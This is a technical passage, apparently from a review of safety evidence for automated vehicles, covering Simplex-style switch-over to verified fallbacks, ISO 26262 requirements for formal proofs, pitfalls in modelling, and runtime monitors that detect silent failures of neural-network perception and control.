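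Eberhart and colleagues also treat timing more simply than NASA's framework does. The logic they use interrupts a controller at the exact instant a condition fails, so the response time in the distance formula has to cover any delay in a real monitor. The proofs for the full design also do not establish that the manoeuvre ends, since the controllers could in principle keep handing control back and forth. Eberhart and colleagues show how a limit on the number of switches, or a timer, can rule this out.

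They also ran simulations with a prototype planner from Mazda as the AI controller. There were no collisions, and the car reached the stopping point in every run where the other vehicles didn't brake. In two runs where one did brake, the second fallback took over temporarily, then returned control to the first, which still got the car to its stopping point.

### Black-Box Simplex

In the designs so far, someone must verify the fallback in advance. This is easy if the fallback brakes in a straight line, but much harder if it has to steer an aircraft around several others. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks while the system is running. (CPS are cyber-physical systems, or machines controlled by software.) In this design, the fallback can be a neural network too, and it can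 make mistakes.

The switch-over logic always stores one plan that it has already checked. A plan is a list of commands that keeps the system safe from the present moment on, provided the system repeats the last command for ever. A car's plan might be to brake to a standstill and stay there. Each cycle then has four steps:

- The AI controller proposes the next command.
- The fallback proposes a whole plan that begins with this command.
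- The logic checks the new plan against a model of the system. If the plan is safe, it replaces the stored one. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the logic keeps the stored one.
- The logic carries out the first command of the stored plan and keeps the rest for the next cycle.

In the braking example, with the obstacle 45 metres away, the new plan might be to accelerate for one cycle and then brake to a halt. This takes 39.4 metres, so the logic accepts it. One cycle later, the same kind of plan would take 41.6 metres, but only 40.9 remain. The logic rejects it and carries out the rest of the old plan, which is to brake.

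The safety proof is another induction. The stored plan is safe at the start, what remains of a safe plan after its first command is also safe, and the logic replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan. The system therefore stays safe whatever the AI controller and the fallback propose. Logic that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, but the car might never move. So Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the system always carries out the AI controller's command if that controller gives only recoverable commands, and the fallback and the logic find and accept a safe plan whenever one exists. They call this second theorem transparency.

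The theorem no longer needs a verified fallback, but it needs a correct check, a safe plan at the start and an accurate model of the system. Mehmood and colleagues consider the need for an accurate model reasonable because conventional proofs about controllers need one too. Their design probably needs a more accurate model, though, because a stored plan is a fixed list of commands, so small errors build up, whereas a conventional fallback keeps measuring the vehicle's position and correcting its course. In one of their tests with simulated robots, uncertainty about each robot's speed made the range of its possible positions grow at every step.

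The most demanding test in the Black-Box Simplex paper used simulated F-16 aircraft that all fly towards the centre of a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks on their own let two come within 175 feet of each other, well under the 500 feet that counts as a near miss. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for fifteen. The checks in these runs used a model without wind or sensor error, so the six-inch margin with fifteen aircraft would mean very little for real aircraft.

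Computing time may also be a problem. Checking a plan for seven robots with simple equations of motion took about 2 milliseconds, even with disturbances included. The F-16 simulation, however, runs about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. Since the logic makes a decision every two seconds, a single processor could simulate only about seven seconds ahead for fifteen aircraft. A real system would need faster code or more processors.

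### The price in performance

All these designs are safe because they switch early, so they often switch unnecessarily. In the braking example, the AI controller loses control at 39.4 metres even if it was about to brake. In the drone example, the fallback's ring can take up most of the airspace. For a drone that flies at up to 10 m/s in each direction, turns at half a radian per second and has its position checked twice a second, NASA's conditions require an inner circle of at least 80 metres in radius and a ring about 64 metres wide. With the smallest permitted inner circle, the AI controller can use only 31 per cent of the area in which the drone is safe.

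The method of proof is also conservative, so the certified recoverable region is often much smaller than the true one. A tool can rarely compute exactly which states a vehicle might reach, so it computes a larger set that is certain to include them all. If this set contains an unsafe state, the tool can't certify the starting point, even if the real vehicle would have stayed safe.

Maderbacher and colleagues reduce this loss by enlarging the certified region during operation. When the AI controller proposes a command that would take the vehicle outside it, their program tries to prove that the fallback could keep the vehicle safe there too. If it succeeds, it adds the new states to the region and leaves the AI controller in charge. They tested this with a simulated racing car on the Spielberg and Silverstone Formula 1 tracks.

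In one test of 15,000 control cycles, or seven and a half laps, the program extended the certified region 2,945 times and used the fallback 123 times. When it tried to certify larger areas at once, it made 803 extensions, but more attempts failed and it used the fallback 268 times. In another test, which started with a moderately large certified region, the number of new proofs fell to about 40 per lap after the first few laps. An ordinary desktop computer took about 20 minutes to compute the initial region, less than a second for each new proof and about 10 milliseconds for a simple decision on whether to switch. If a vehicle can't finish a proof in time, it can use the fallback and run the proof later.

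These are encouraging figures, but the car in the model can change speed instantaneously and its position is known exactly. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, measured what happens when the model is less certain. They worked with a one-tenth-scale racing car, both as hardware and in simulation. Twenty times a second, their program computes everywhere the car could be during the next second if it keeps to the AI controller's current command. If that area touches an obstacle, the fallback takes over. They then widened the range of values that the car's acceleration and motor constants might have, and recorded how much of the time a neural network that steers from camera images stayed in control:

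| Uncertainty in the car's constants | Network in control, exact position known | Network in control, position estimated from sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 77% |
| 20% | 63% | 58% |
| 30% | 45% | 42% |
| 45% | 38% | 2% |

Bounds wide enough to cover the real uncertainty can thus leave the AI controller rarely in control. A developer under commercial pressure would be tempted to choose narrower bounds, and the proof would still succeed if they were too narrow. An assessor should therefore ask where each bound came from and whether anyone changed it after seeing how often the vehicle switched. Needless switching can also be dangerous, as in ISO's example of a car that brakes for a road sign.

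Switching back also reduces performance. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a delivery robot whose fallback keeps control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest time it had needed in simulation to bring the robot back to its path. On a track with sharp corners, the trained network averaged 0.73 m/s on its own and 0.49 m/s inside the switch-over design. On a gently curving track, the design barely reduced performance because the network seldom came near the switching boundary.

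### Failures in experiments

Both studies used unverified parts, and their results show what can then go wrong. Musau and colleagues chose a fallback that steers towards the largest gap, without proving it safe. The switch-over design eliminated all collisions for a simple controller that follows a fixed path. With the neural network at 1.5 m/s, two opposing cars and obstacles on the track, it only reduced the share of runs with collisions from 100 to 80 per cent.

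In another set-up, a gap-following controller driving at 0.5 m/s against two opponents had no collisions on its own, but collided in every run once the switch-over design was added. There were only five runs per set-up, and Musau and colleagues don't explain the result. The opponents may have hit the car from behind, since they were driving at 0.5 m/s and the fallback drives at no more than 0.3 m/s.

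The design also omits one step of the induction. It checks that the AI controller's command won't cause a collision within one second, but not that the fallback could still avoid one afterwards. Musau and colleagues acknowledge that the car can therefore reach a state from which a collision is unavoidable. In later runs they eliminated the remaining collisions by checking much further ahead, which put the fallback in control far more of the time.

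Jäger and colleagues estimated their recoverable region from about 1.19 million simulations, and predicted from these that the robot would never stray more than 0.681 metres from its path. With a deliberately undertrained network, it strayed by 0.936 metres. This was still within their safety limit of 1 metre, and far less than the 2.75 metres the same network reached on its own. Jäger and colleagues attribute the wrong prediction to sharp turns that their simulations hadn't covered. A proof would have covered every path in its model, but it would have been just as wrong about this track if the model had left out sharp turns.

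### The premises

The theorem's conclusion is about real motion, which makes it worth more to a safety case than BMW's result about operating modes. It holds for a real vehicle only if the following premises are true:

1. **State estimates stay within a stated bound.** The logic must know the vehicle's position and speed, and the distance to every relevant obstacle, to within the error that the proof allows. In the braking example the allowance was 2 metres, and an error of 5 metres led to a crash. Evidence for this premise has to come from the sensors and the perception software, which often includes machine learning of its own.

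2. **The delay is bounded.** The logic must run on time, and its decision must reach the brakes within the time that the proof allows. If the car in the example switches at 39.4 metres with a perfect sensor but misses a single cycle, it can hit the obstacle at 8.7 m/s. On the scale car's own computer, the program of Musau and colleagues missed up to 1.6 per cent of its deadlines on average, depending on the settings.

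3. **The AI controller's commands reach the actuators only through the switch.** If the AI software can send a command straight to the brakes or steering, or can corrupt the logic's memory, the fallback may not really be in control after a switch. The proof treats this separation as a fact, so the safety case needs evidence of isolation.

4. **The fallback is competent.** From every state in the recoverable region, it must be able to do what the proof credits it with. If the brakes deliver only 4 m/s² where the proof has 6, the car in the example hits the obstacle at 11.9 m/s. Black-Box Simplex doesn't need a competent fallback, but it does need a correct check and a vehicle that carries out the stored plan as the model predicts.

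5. **The environment stays within the model.** The obstacle in the example must not start moving towards the car, and a steep hill must not let the car accelerate by more than 3 m/s². In traffic, this premise also covers how hard other drivers brake, whether they can run into the car from behind, and any kind of road or manoeuvre that the model leaves out.

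## What ISO 26262 asks before a proof counts as evidence

The developer has to show that a proof can be trusted before an assessor considers its premises. ISO 26262 contains little specifically about proofs, and most of its relevant requirements concern the tools, specifications and reviews behind any evidence.

### Where the standard lists formal verification

Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software, from safety requirements through the architecture and individual units to tests of the complete program (ISO, 2018). ISO confirmed this edition, the current one, in November 2024 and has begun work on a successor. Part 6 lists formal verification as a method for verifying both the software architecture and software units, the smallest pieces that developers specify and test on their own.

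The standard grades each method for each ASIL as highly recommended, recommended, or neither. According to a summary by AbsInt, which sells code-analysis tools, the 2011 edition recommends formal verification of the architecture at ASIL C and D. The 2018 edition keeps that grade and gives formal verification the same one at unit level. It makes no recommendation for or against formal verification at ASIL A and B. Control-flow analysis traces the order in which instructions can run, and data-flow analysis traces how values pass between them. For the architecture, both rank higher than formal verification, as they are recommended at ASIL A and B and highly recommended at C and D.

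A developer has very little obligation to use a method rated "recommended". The developer must choose a suitable combination from each list of alternative methods, preferably the more strongly recommended ones, and give a rationale for the choice. A company can therefore complete ASIL D switch-over logic without a formal proof if its inspections, analyses and tests are adequate together. A company that has a proof can cite it in the rationale but can't drop its tests for that reason alone. The UK Ministry of Defence rates formal proof considerably more highly.

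A proof can still save work elsewhere. NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* shows clause by clause how the company's process for writing software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language designed for proof, meets the standard. If unproved code has more than ten independent paths, the developer must simplify it or justify the complexity. NVIDIA exempts proved code from this limit because the proof tool has already ruled out run-time errors, such as division by zero.

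### Proofs about feedback systems

Part 6 of ISO 26262 typically treats software as something that turns inputs into outputs. The standard covers formal methods only at the software level, as Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*. It therefore has no recommendations on proofs about feedback systems, in which each output changes the surroundings and so affects the next input.

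A car in traffic is a feedback system, and its mistakes can take a long time to show. In an example from Krook and colleagues, an automated car decides to pass a pedestrian who is standing too close to the road. After that decision, the car can no longer brake in time, but nothing goes wrong unless the pedestrian steps out, perhaps seconds or minutes later. A reviewer who compared single outputs with single inputs could easily miss the error.

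All the collision proofs in the previous section concern feedback systems, so the standard gives no guidance on the results that would be most valuable to a safety case. BMW's result is also hard to place in the standard. Schmid and colleagues present it as system-level verification because the model spans several control units with their power supplies and buses. ISO 26262 doesn't forbid such evidence, but the developer has to argue for it without a table entry to cite. Krook and colleagues, who propose a safety-case structure for the purpose, found that earlier proofs about automotive feedback systems had not shown how to make that argument.

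### Confidence in the tool

A tool that wrongly reports success can make a faulty design look proven. ISO 26262 has a general procedure for software tools, which covers compilers and test programs as well as model checkers:

1. Tool impact: engineers list what they use the tool for and ask whether a malfunction could introduce a safety-related error or fail to detect one. If it couldn't, the tool needs no qualification.
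2. Error detection: if it could, they judge how likely other measures are to prevent or catch the malfunction. The grades are high, medium and low.
3. Confidence level: high detection gives tool confidence level 1 (TCL1), medium gives TCL2 and low gives TCL3. The names are slightly misleading, since TCL3 marks the tools that need the most scrutiny.
4. Qualification: a tool at TCL1 needs none. For TCL2 and TCL3, the developer can point to a record of successful use, evaluate how the supplier developed the tool, validate the tool with tests, or use one developed to a safety standard.

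A model checker clearly has an impact, because engineers rely on it to find errors. Other measures may not catch what it misses. Road tests, for instance, would probably not have revealed the one real fault in BMW's logic.

Schmid and colleagues treated NuSMV as a black box and qualified it together with the control program that selected the failure cases. A false alarm would only have wasted their time, but a missed violation could have left a fault in the car. They identified two likely causes of a missed violation: the check might not have run, or it might have run with the wrong specifications. To test for these, they put deliberate faults into the state machines and the communication links, altered the matrix of failure combinations, and confirmed that violations appeared. They also limited how many people could use the tool.

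They argue that a sample of cases is enough because the aim is to show that the tool is accurate, not to cover every case. That is reasonable for an established tool such as NuSMV, but it means that confidence in an exhaustive search rests partly on a sample of faults that somebody thought of. A bug in NuSMV that affected only an unusual formula could go undetected. NVIDIA leaves more of this work to its supplier, AdaCore, which qualifies any of the Ada tools classified as TCL2 or TCL3 for use on ASIL D software.

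### Checking the specifications

An accurate tool can still check the wrong property. Most of BMW's properties have the form "if this failure occurs, the car must reach that mode". In logic, such a statement is true whenever its condition is false. If an engineer mistypes the condition so that it is never true, the property passes even if the switch-over logic is faulty.

The negation tests guard against this. Schmid and colleagues chose failure combinations that between them covered all the specifications, and compared three versions of each property:

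| Version of the property | Result if the property is sound |
|---|---|
| As written | No violation |
| Required mode negated | Violation |
| Condition and required mode both negated | No violation |

A violation with the second version shows that the condition does arise and that the tool is checking the mode. If the violation disappears with the third version, that indicates the condition triggered it. The tests can't detect a condition that nobody wrote down, so experts also reviewed the properties for completeness.

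ISO 26262 then requires an independent review. According to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, reviewers examine the safety plan, safety analyses, safety concept and safety case, and how independent they must be depends on the ASIL. Verbal assurances don't count. BMW's review also covered the simplifications in the model, such as its synchronised state machines. No tool can determine whether such simplifications are acceptable.

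### How a faulty controller can be "proved" safe

A model can be wrong in ways that these checks may not catch. In *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022) built two models of a car with a faulty safety controller and proved both safe without any mistakes in reasoning. They used KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for the logic in which NASA's researchers stated their general rule.

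In each control cycle of the models, the environment places an obstacle ahead and a nominal controller, about which little is known, requests an acceleration. The safety controller then either passes the request on or brakes as hard as it can. The car must never go past the obstacle. Since no controller could stop for an obstacle that appears right in front of a moving car, the models assume that the obstacle is always at least one braking distance away. Differential dynamic logic discards every run that breaks such an assumption, so a proof that "all runs are safe" covers only the remaining runs.

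The safety controller in the first model checks only that the car can't reach the obstacle during the next cycle. It leaves out the distance the car then needs to stop, which is the last term in the switching-distance formula. The car in the earlier braking example would stay under the AI controller until it was about 4 metres from the obstacle, but it should have switched at 39.4 metres.

Selvaraj and colleagues give a numerical example of how the proof succeeds anyway. A car is standing still with an obstacle 1 metre ahead. The cycle lasts one second and the greatest possible acceleration is 2 m/s², which would take the car exactly 1 metre, so the safety controller allows a request for 1.8 m/s². A second later the car has covered 0.9 metres and is moving at 1.8 m/s. Braking at 3 m/s², it needs 0.54 metres to stop but has only 0.1 metres left, so in reality it would crash. The model, however,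 applies the premise again at the start of the next cycle, which discards every run in which the obstacle has stayed where it was. The proof succeeds because the only runs left are those in which the obstacle has moved at least 0.44 metres further away.

Selvaraj and colleagues call this an exploiting controller, and they proved that a condition on the invariant excludes it. The invariant is the statement that induction proves true at the start and after every cycle. In every state that satisfies it, the model must still allow whatever could reasonably happen in the environment, which here includes the obstacle staying where it is. The faulty proof used a weak invariant, that the car has not yet passed the obstacle. This fails the condition because it includes the state where the car is at 0.9 metres and can no longer stop in time. A stronger invariant, that the car can still stop in time,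 describes the recoverable region and meets the condition. With this invariant, the proof of the faulty controller fails.

The other model has the same faulty controller and the added premise that the nominal controller never requests an acceleration that would take the car further in one cycle than its braking distance. The obstacle is always at least that far away, so the car can't hit it whatever the safety controller does. An engineer could delete the safety controller from the model and the proof would still succeed. Selvaraj and colleagues call such a safety controller unchallenged.

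In the extreme case, the premises contradict each other and rule out every run. Any property is then provable, since no run is left to break it, and the proof is vacuous. Engineers can detect this by checking that at least one run exists and satisfies the property. The unchallenged controller passes that check because many runs remain. Selvaraj and colleagues proved a stricter condition, that there is at least one run in which the invariant would fail without the safety controller.

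They then restored the missing braking distance, removed the extra premise, and proved the corrected model safe with both conditions in place. A negation test like BMW's would not have exposed either faulty model. Each still contains runs in which the car stays short of the obstacle, so a negated safety property would have failed, as it should.

A monitor in the real car could check for broken premises and switch to the fallback, but this would come too late for the exploiting controller. Selvaraj and colleagues point out that the car has already taken the unsafe action by the time the monitor detects the problem. For the unchallenged controller, the monitor might cause needless braking.

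The two conditions don't exclude every modelling error, since a model with an optimistic braking rate could satisfy both. But they take little work compared with the proof itself. ISO 26262 has no guidance on proofs about feedback systems, so an assessor has to know to ask for these conditions.

### From the model to the shipped code

BMW's result applies to a model, and only simulations and tests link that model to the real software. There are at least two ways to strengthen that link.

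One approach is to generate the code from the model. Ansys' *Efficient Development of Safe Automotive Software with ISO 26262 and ASPICE* (2022) describes a process in which engineers draw the logic in the company's SCADE tools and a qualified generator produces the program. According to Ansys, developers then no longer need to review the code or test it against the model. Ansys is describing its own product, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because evidence about the generator replaces evidence about each program it produces.

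The other approach is to prove the code directly, as NVIDIA does. Its developers write requirements as contracts, which are formal statements placed with the code's declarations, and use a tool called GNATprove to show that the code fulfils them. People still check by hand that every requirement is correct and complete. Developers use ordinary inspection and testing for requirements they can't express as contracts.

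Even a proof about source code usually leaves out running time and memory use, and the standard requires an upper estimate of both. AbsInt notes that a program's longest running time depends on where its instructions and data sit in memory, which can change when developers link the parts into one program, so they should analyse the final executable. For switch-over logic, this analysis is part of the evidence that the delay is bounded. Stack overflow, in which a program outgrows the memory set aside for it, also matters because it can affect every safety function unpredictably.

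### Keeping a proof current

A proof applies to one version of the design, and after a small change it may no longer show that the safety goal is met, even though no tool reports a problem. Suppose BMW's developers made the logic less sensitive to glitches by waiting six cycles instead of three before treating a silent unit as failed. They update the model and the property, and NuSMV again finds no violation, because the property measures time only from the moment the failure is confirmed. Confirmation now takes 60 ms and the property allows the fallback another 150 ms, so the total can reach 210 ms, which exceeds the safety goal's limit of 200 ms. Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the model or the requirements mean reworking the formal specifications.

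Changes outside the logic can also matter. Retraining the AI controller doesn't require a new proof if the new version still satisfies the same premises. If an update lets the car in the braking example accelerate at 4 m/s² instead of the 3 m/s² used in the proof, the switching distance grows from 39.4 to 40.1 metres, and logic that still uses the old figure switches too late.

*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that automates much of the work of updating evidence. The method uses RoboChart, a language for modelling robot software as state machines. An engineer writes each requirement by filling in a template. Software then turns the requirement into a formal property, runs a model checker or a proof assistant, and replaces the old result in the safety case with the new one. If the check fails,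 the safety case records the failure. When only the model has changed, nobody has to rewrite anything.

Yan and colleagues tried this on four robots, including an underwater vehicle with a safety component that watches for dangerous behaviour. Their usual model checker couldn't handle the real numbers in this component's model, so they used a proof assistant to show that the component can't deadlock. Generating the properties and inserting the evidence took less than 0.7 seconds for each robot. The checks took longer. One requirement about a mail robot's battery took about 40 seconds to check for each of eight positions.

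Filling in a template takes an engineer five to ten minutes per requirement. Yan and colleagues estimate that this saves three to ten minutes writing a formal property and one or two minutes updating the safety case. The first run therefore saves little or no time, and most of the benefit comes when the model changes later. The examples were small, with at most 25 states and four properties each. Automating the paperwork would not shorten BMW's week-long check of double failures.

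Automated checks also can't establish whether a property still captures what the engineers meant. One of the four examples is a painting robot that must set its target voltage to zero when its power supply goes off. The template for this requirement checks that the controller can produce only allowed sequences of events. A controller that froze when the power went off would produce no forbidden sequence, so it would pass. A separate deadlock check could catch the freeze, as could another template that sets a deadline for the response. An engineer who wants to show that switch-over logic hands over control in time should use the template with the deadline.

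### Industrial and aviation standards

IEC 61508, from which ISO 26262 derives, recommends formal proof at its second and third integrity levels and highly recommends it at the fourth and highest. Engineers usually compare ASIL D with the third level, so for cars the two standards recommend formal proof about equally strongly.

Aviation has more detailed rules. Zhao, Sanán and colleagues (2017) note in *High-Assurance Separation Kernels* that DO-178C, the 2011 guideline for aircraft software, has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. They add that the Common Criteria, a standard for computer security, requires formal methods at its highest levels. DO-333 doesn't require them, but it lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis under certain conditions. The notation must have a mathematically defined meaning, and developers must justify their claim that the method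 is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as true. A proof about source code counts as evidence about the executable only if developers show that compilation preserved the property. Some tests on the real hardware are still necessary.

DO-333 also requires developers to describe and justify every assumption behind an analysis. For BMW's logic, that would include the assumption that the driving-strategy unit reports its own functional failures.

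## Evidence that the AI component's failures are detected in time

BMW's switch-over logic reacts to missing signals and reported faults, but an AI controller that misjudges a scene may produce neither and keep sending well-formed commands at the usual rate. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) call a confident but wrong output a silent failure when it comes without a crash, an exception or an error code. A separate monitor has to detect such a failure before the verified logic can act.

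### Three kinds of trigger

A monitor can look for such a failure in three ways. It can check the AI controller's proposed action against a physical rule, such as the stopping distance in the braking example. It can test whether the camera image or other input to the AI component resembles the training data. Or it can use the AI component's uncertainty about its output.

For a safety case, a missed alarm is a dangerous failure that leaves the AI controller in charge, and a false alarm is a switch that safety didn't require. In detail:

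| Trigger | Missed alarm | False alarm | What engineers can prove | What they have to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical rule | An action takes the vehicle out of the recoverable region without an alarm. | The monitor rejects an action that would have been safe. | The rule catches every unsafe action, provided that positions, speeds and delays stay within stated bounds. | How often they do stay within those bounds, and how often the rule interrupts safe driving. |
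| Unfamiliar input | The AI component misjudges an input that the monitor accepts as familiar. | The monitor rejects an input that the AI component handles correctly. | The program computes its score and applies its threshold correctly. | How well the score predicts misjudgements. |
| Uncertainty | The AI component is wrong but confident. | The AI component is unsure but right. | For some measures, an average error rate under certain assumptions. | Error rates in the situations that matter for safety. |

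The definitions for unfamiliar inputs differ from the usual ones in machine learning, where a detector does well if it flags unfamiliar inputs and accepts familiar ones. An AI component can misjudge a familiar street and handle an unfamiliar one well, so a detector that is perfect by the usual definition can still miss dangerous failures.

Some measures of uncertainty come with mathematical proofs, but Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in safety-case templates from the consultancy Adelard, point out that these proofs depend on assumptions that need evidence of their own. For example, conformal prediction produces a set of possible labels that contains the right one in, say, 95 per cent of cases. This guarantee holds only if new inputs come from the same source as the inputs used for calibration. It is also an average over all inputs, so a detector could meet it and still be wrong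 about most cyclists at night.

### Physical rules and the perception behind them

A physical rule works best when the monitor can directly measure everything it needs. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) describe two machines they built whose monitors can do this. Both machines use a neural network as the AI controller.

In the first, a small network balances a rod on the end of a rotating arm. Sensors on the joints measure both angles. Every 2 milliseconds the monitor combines the angles and their rates of change into an index, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. If the index reaches 1, a conventional controller takes over and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1. In one test somebody pushed the rod hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the conventional controller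 recovered it.

Even this monitor gives no guarantee, because it checks the rod's present state, and a guarantee requires checking the state one step ahead. Nesti and colleagues left that check out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the region was cautious. To test the estimate, they sampled states along its boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent. The conventional controller did not fail from any of the sampled states, but they acknowledge that sampling gives no absolute guarantee.

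The second machine is a rover that drives along a corridor about two metres wide. Its laser distance sensor (LiDAR) scans the corridor ten times a second, and the monitor reduces each scan to three distances: straight ahead and 45 degrees to either side. As an obstacle gets closer, the monitor limits the speed to 1.5 m/s and then 1 m/s, and finally stops the rover until a person lets it continue. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within the 100 milliseconds between scans. When they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack, the rover still completed the course.

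Nesti and colleagues describe individual runs and give no miss rate. They also kept the side distances small, because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in the narrow corridor. But neither monitor contains any machine learning, so neither raises the doubts that a learned component would. Nesti and colleagues chose LiDAR over the camera for the rover's monitor partly for this reason.

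A road vehicle usually needs more than this. The rover can stop for anything close to it, but a car constantly passes lamp posts, parked cars and people on the pavement at short range. To judge which of them might end up in the car's path, the monitor has to classify them, usually with a neural network.

The physical rule remains exact, but its inputs now come from another learned component. If that component overlooks a pedestrian, the rule calculates as if the pedestrian were not there. The proof in the braking example allowed for a position error of up to 2 metres, but that allowance does not cover a pedestrian who goes undetected. The safety case therefore needs a further premise, that perception reports every relevant obstacle early enough, and the evidence for that premise is a measured miss rate.

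Those rates can be high. In 2021, Bloomfield and colleagues considered it plausible that a tracking system would identify 80 per cent of pedestrians visible for at least a second. Newer systems probably do better, and combining sensors helps. Bloomfield and colleagues calculated that five sensors that are each right 90 per cent of the time reach 99.1 per cent by majority vote, but only if they fail independently. Rain, or an object missing from all their training data, could make several fail at once.

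### Unfamiliar inputs and the SMIRK braking system

The most detailed public evidence on a detector of unfamiliar inputs comes from SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete safety case for its learned part, together with the code and the data. They kept the operational design domain very small: a rural road on a clear day, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The system works in five steps:

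1. The radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds.
2. A neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If it finds one, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. Simple rules reject impossible cases, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. The car brakes as hard as it can.

The second network is an autoencoder, which compresses a picture into 1,024 numbers and then rebuilds the picture from them. Because it has learned only from training pictures, it rebuilds similar ones well and others badly. SMIRK rejects a picture as unfamiliar if the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version exceeds 0.004.

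In SMIRK, an alarm from the autoencoder cancels the braking, whereas in a switch-over design it would activate the fallback. Borg and colleagues wanted to stop the car from braking for objects such as traffic cones, because needless emergency braking can also kill and the driver cannot counteract it. In this design, a false alarm prevents the car from braking for a real pedestrian.

A separate team of engineers tested both networks on about 209,000 images that the developers had not used:

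| Error | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK meets the limit on false detections only with the autoencoder, but the autoencoder multiplies the number of missed pedestrians by almost eighteen. Borg and colleagues count the last row as a pass because they apply a limit of 3 per cent in their results. Their written requirement is that 99 per cent of sequences should be free of repeated misses, and the system doesn't meet it with the autoencoder.

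The test images contained three simulated people who were absent from the training data: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. The autoencoder added 2,762 misses, of which 2,546 were of the construction worker. It presumably rejected him because nobody in the training data wore clothes like his, although the pedestrian detector on its own had missed him in only 54 of about 67,600 images. On the developers' own test images, which showed two people in everyday or office clothes, the autoencoder had added only about 20 misses.

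The detector's input also matters. Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole image. This looked promising for detecting large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but the autoencoder barely responded to a strange object on the road. They then gave it only the area around the detected pedestrian. At close range it couldn't reliably tell cylinders from people, probably because the training data contained few close-up images, so they turned it off for anything nearer than 10 metres.

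### The AI component's own uncertainty

Bloomfield and colleagues describe two ways to obtain a measure of confidence from a neural network. In one, the network learns to output a confidence value *c* between 0 and 1 alongside its prediction *P*. During training, the developers score the mixture *cP* + (1 − *c*)*T*, where *T* is the right answer. Lowering *c* moves the mixture towards *T* and reduces the error, but incurs a penalty. The network therefore scores best if it reports low confidence only where its prediction is likely to be wrong. The resulting *c* is not a probability, so engineers have to determine by testing the value below which the fallback should take over.

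The other method makes many small changes to the input, mostly to the features with the greatest effect on the output, and counts how often the answer stays the same. If 97 of 100 altered images still produce the label "pedestrian", the confidence is 97 per cent. The method works with any network, but it measures only how stable an answer is, and a network can give the same wrong answer every time. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore advise using it only alongside other monitors.

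Yang and Wang tested a trigger that combines confidence with consistency over time. Their framework, FAME, generates monitors from rules in temporal logic. The rule they tested required any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead to be detected with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames. They applied the monitor to a widely used object detector in a driving simulator. In 100 runs with clear visibility, the monitor raised no false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6 per cent. In another 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed silently in 31, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures.

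In the two it missed, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang consider this a gap in the rules and propose adding a rule that the detector must never label a pedestrian as a statue. Developers could check that rule in a simulator, where they know who is a pedestrian, but a monitor on the road couldn't apply it without that information.

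A run could also count as a failure without any risk of a collision, so the catch rate of 29 out of 31 is not the share of dangerous events caught. In one such run, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian on the pavement, and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. In a more serious run, low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and the detector lost a nearby pedestrian for twelve frames. The monitor caught this failure because it had already been tracking the pedestrian. If the detector had never found the pedestrian, the rule would have had nothing to check.

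### The shape of the argument

The Adelard templates divide the claim that a monitored component is safe into three parts: the learned component performs to a stated level, the monitor detects any departure from the permitted region, and a recovery function brings the system back. They add a further claim that these three together are enough, which Bloomfield and colleagues consider the important one. This claim is easy to leave out because each part can have good evidence of its own even when the monitor and the learned component fail in the same situations.

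Reviewers then attach defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false, and the developer has to answer each with evidence, a design change or a narrower claim. The templates' defeaters for monitors came out of workshops with specialists. For example, a monitor might sometimes finish its checks too late, rely on a confidence measure that nobody has validated properly, or be so sensitive that it makes the rest of the system less safe. SMIRK's construction worker would be a good example of the last.

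In their worked example, Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the monitor, because it needs a higher degree of assurance than the component it watches. Where that isn't possible, the monitor needs the same kind of evidence as any other learned component. AMLAS, a method from the University of York that Borg and colleagues followed for SMIRK, sets out how to produce it. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its six stages:

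1. Define the component's role, its surroundings and the safety requirements that fall to it.
2. Translate those requirements into quantities that engineers can measure on a trained model.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and record the reasons for each choice.
5. Verify the model independently on data the developers haven't used.
6. Install it in the real system, test it there and keep monitoring it.

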